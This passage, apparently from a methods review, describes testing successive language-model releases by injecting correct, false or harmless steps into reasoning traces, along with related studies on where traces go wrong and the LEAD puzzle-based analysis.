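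Running this test on every release can distinguish failures that produce the same wrong answer. If one release goes wrong at the addition and the next at the box size, both answer 10, but the item is no longer evidence that a single weakness has lasted. A shared cause is much more likely if five releases all fail at the same step and do so again on fresh variants. The test still can't show whether that cause is the architecture, the training or a gap in the data.

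As in other injected-fault tests, the tester also needs some continuations with no inserted step and some with a harmless one, such as "the library has two shelves". A correct step may help partly because it shortens the remaining work. Testing four versions of an item on five releases, with ten continuations of each version per release, takes 200 runs. With most closed models, the tester would have to put the step in the prompt instead.

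On long problems, it is hard to know where to cut the trace. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a trace where the model's uncertainty about its next tokens best predicts a wrong final answer. For some combinations of model and benchmark, an early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole, which suggests that the model had already taken a wrong approach. For others, the whole trace was a better predictor. The method needs no injected errors, but it finds a typical point across many traces and doesn't locate the faulty step in a particular one. It could therefore be used to choose where to start inserting steps.

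None of the studies discussed so far tests successive releases by injecting both correct and false steps into problems they keep failing, though other studies may have. *LEAD* (2026) includes a similar analysis but does not compare releases. It gives a model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and has it write down every move and the resulting state. This distinguishes wrong moves from right moves whose results the model records incorrectly. In another condition, the model receives only the current state and has to produce one move and the next state. A tester could repeat both conditions with each new release and replace some of the states with false ones.
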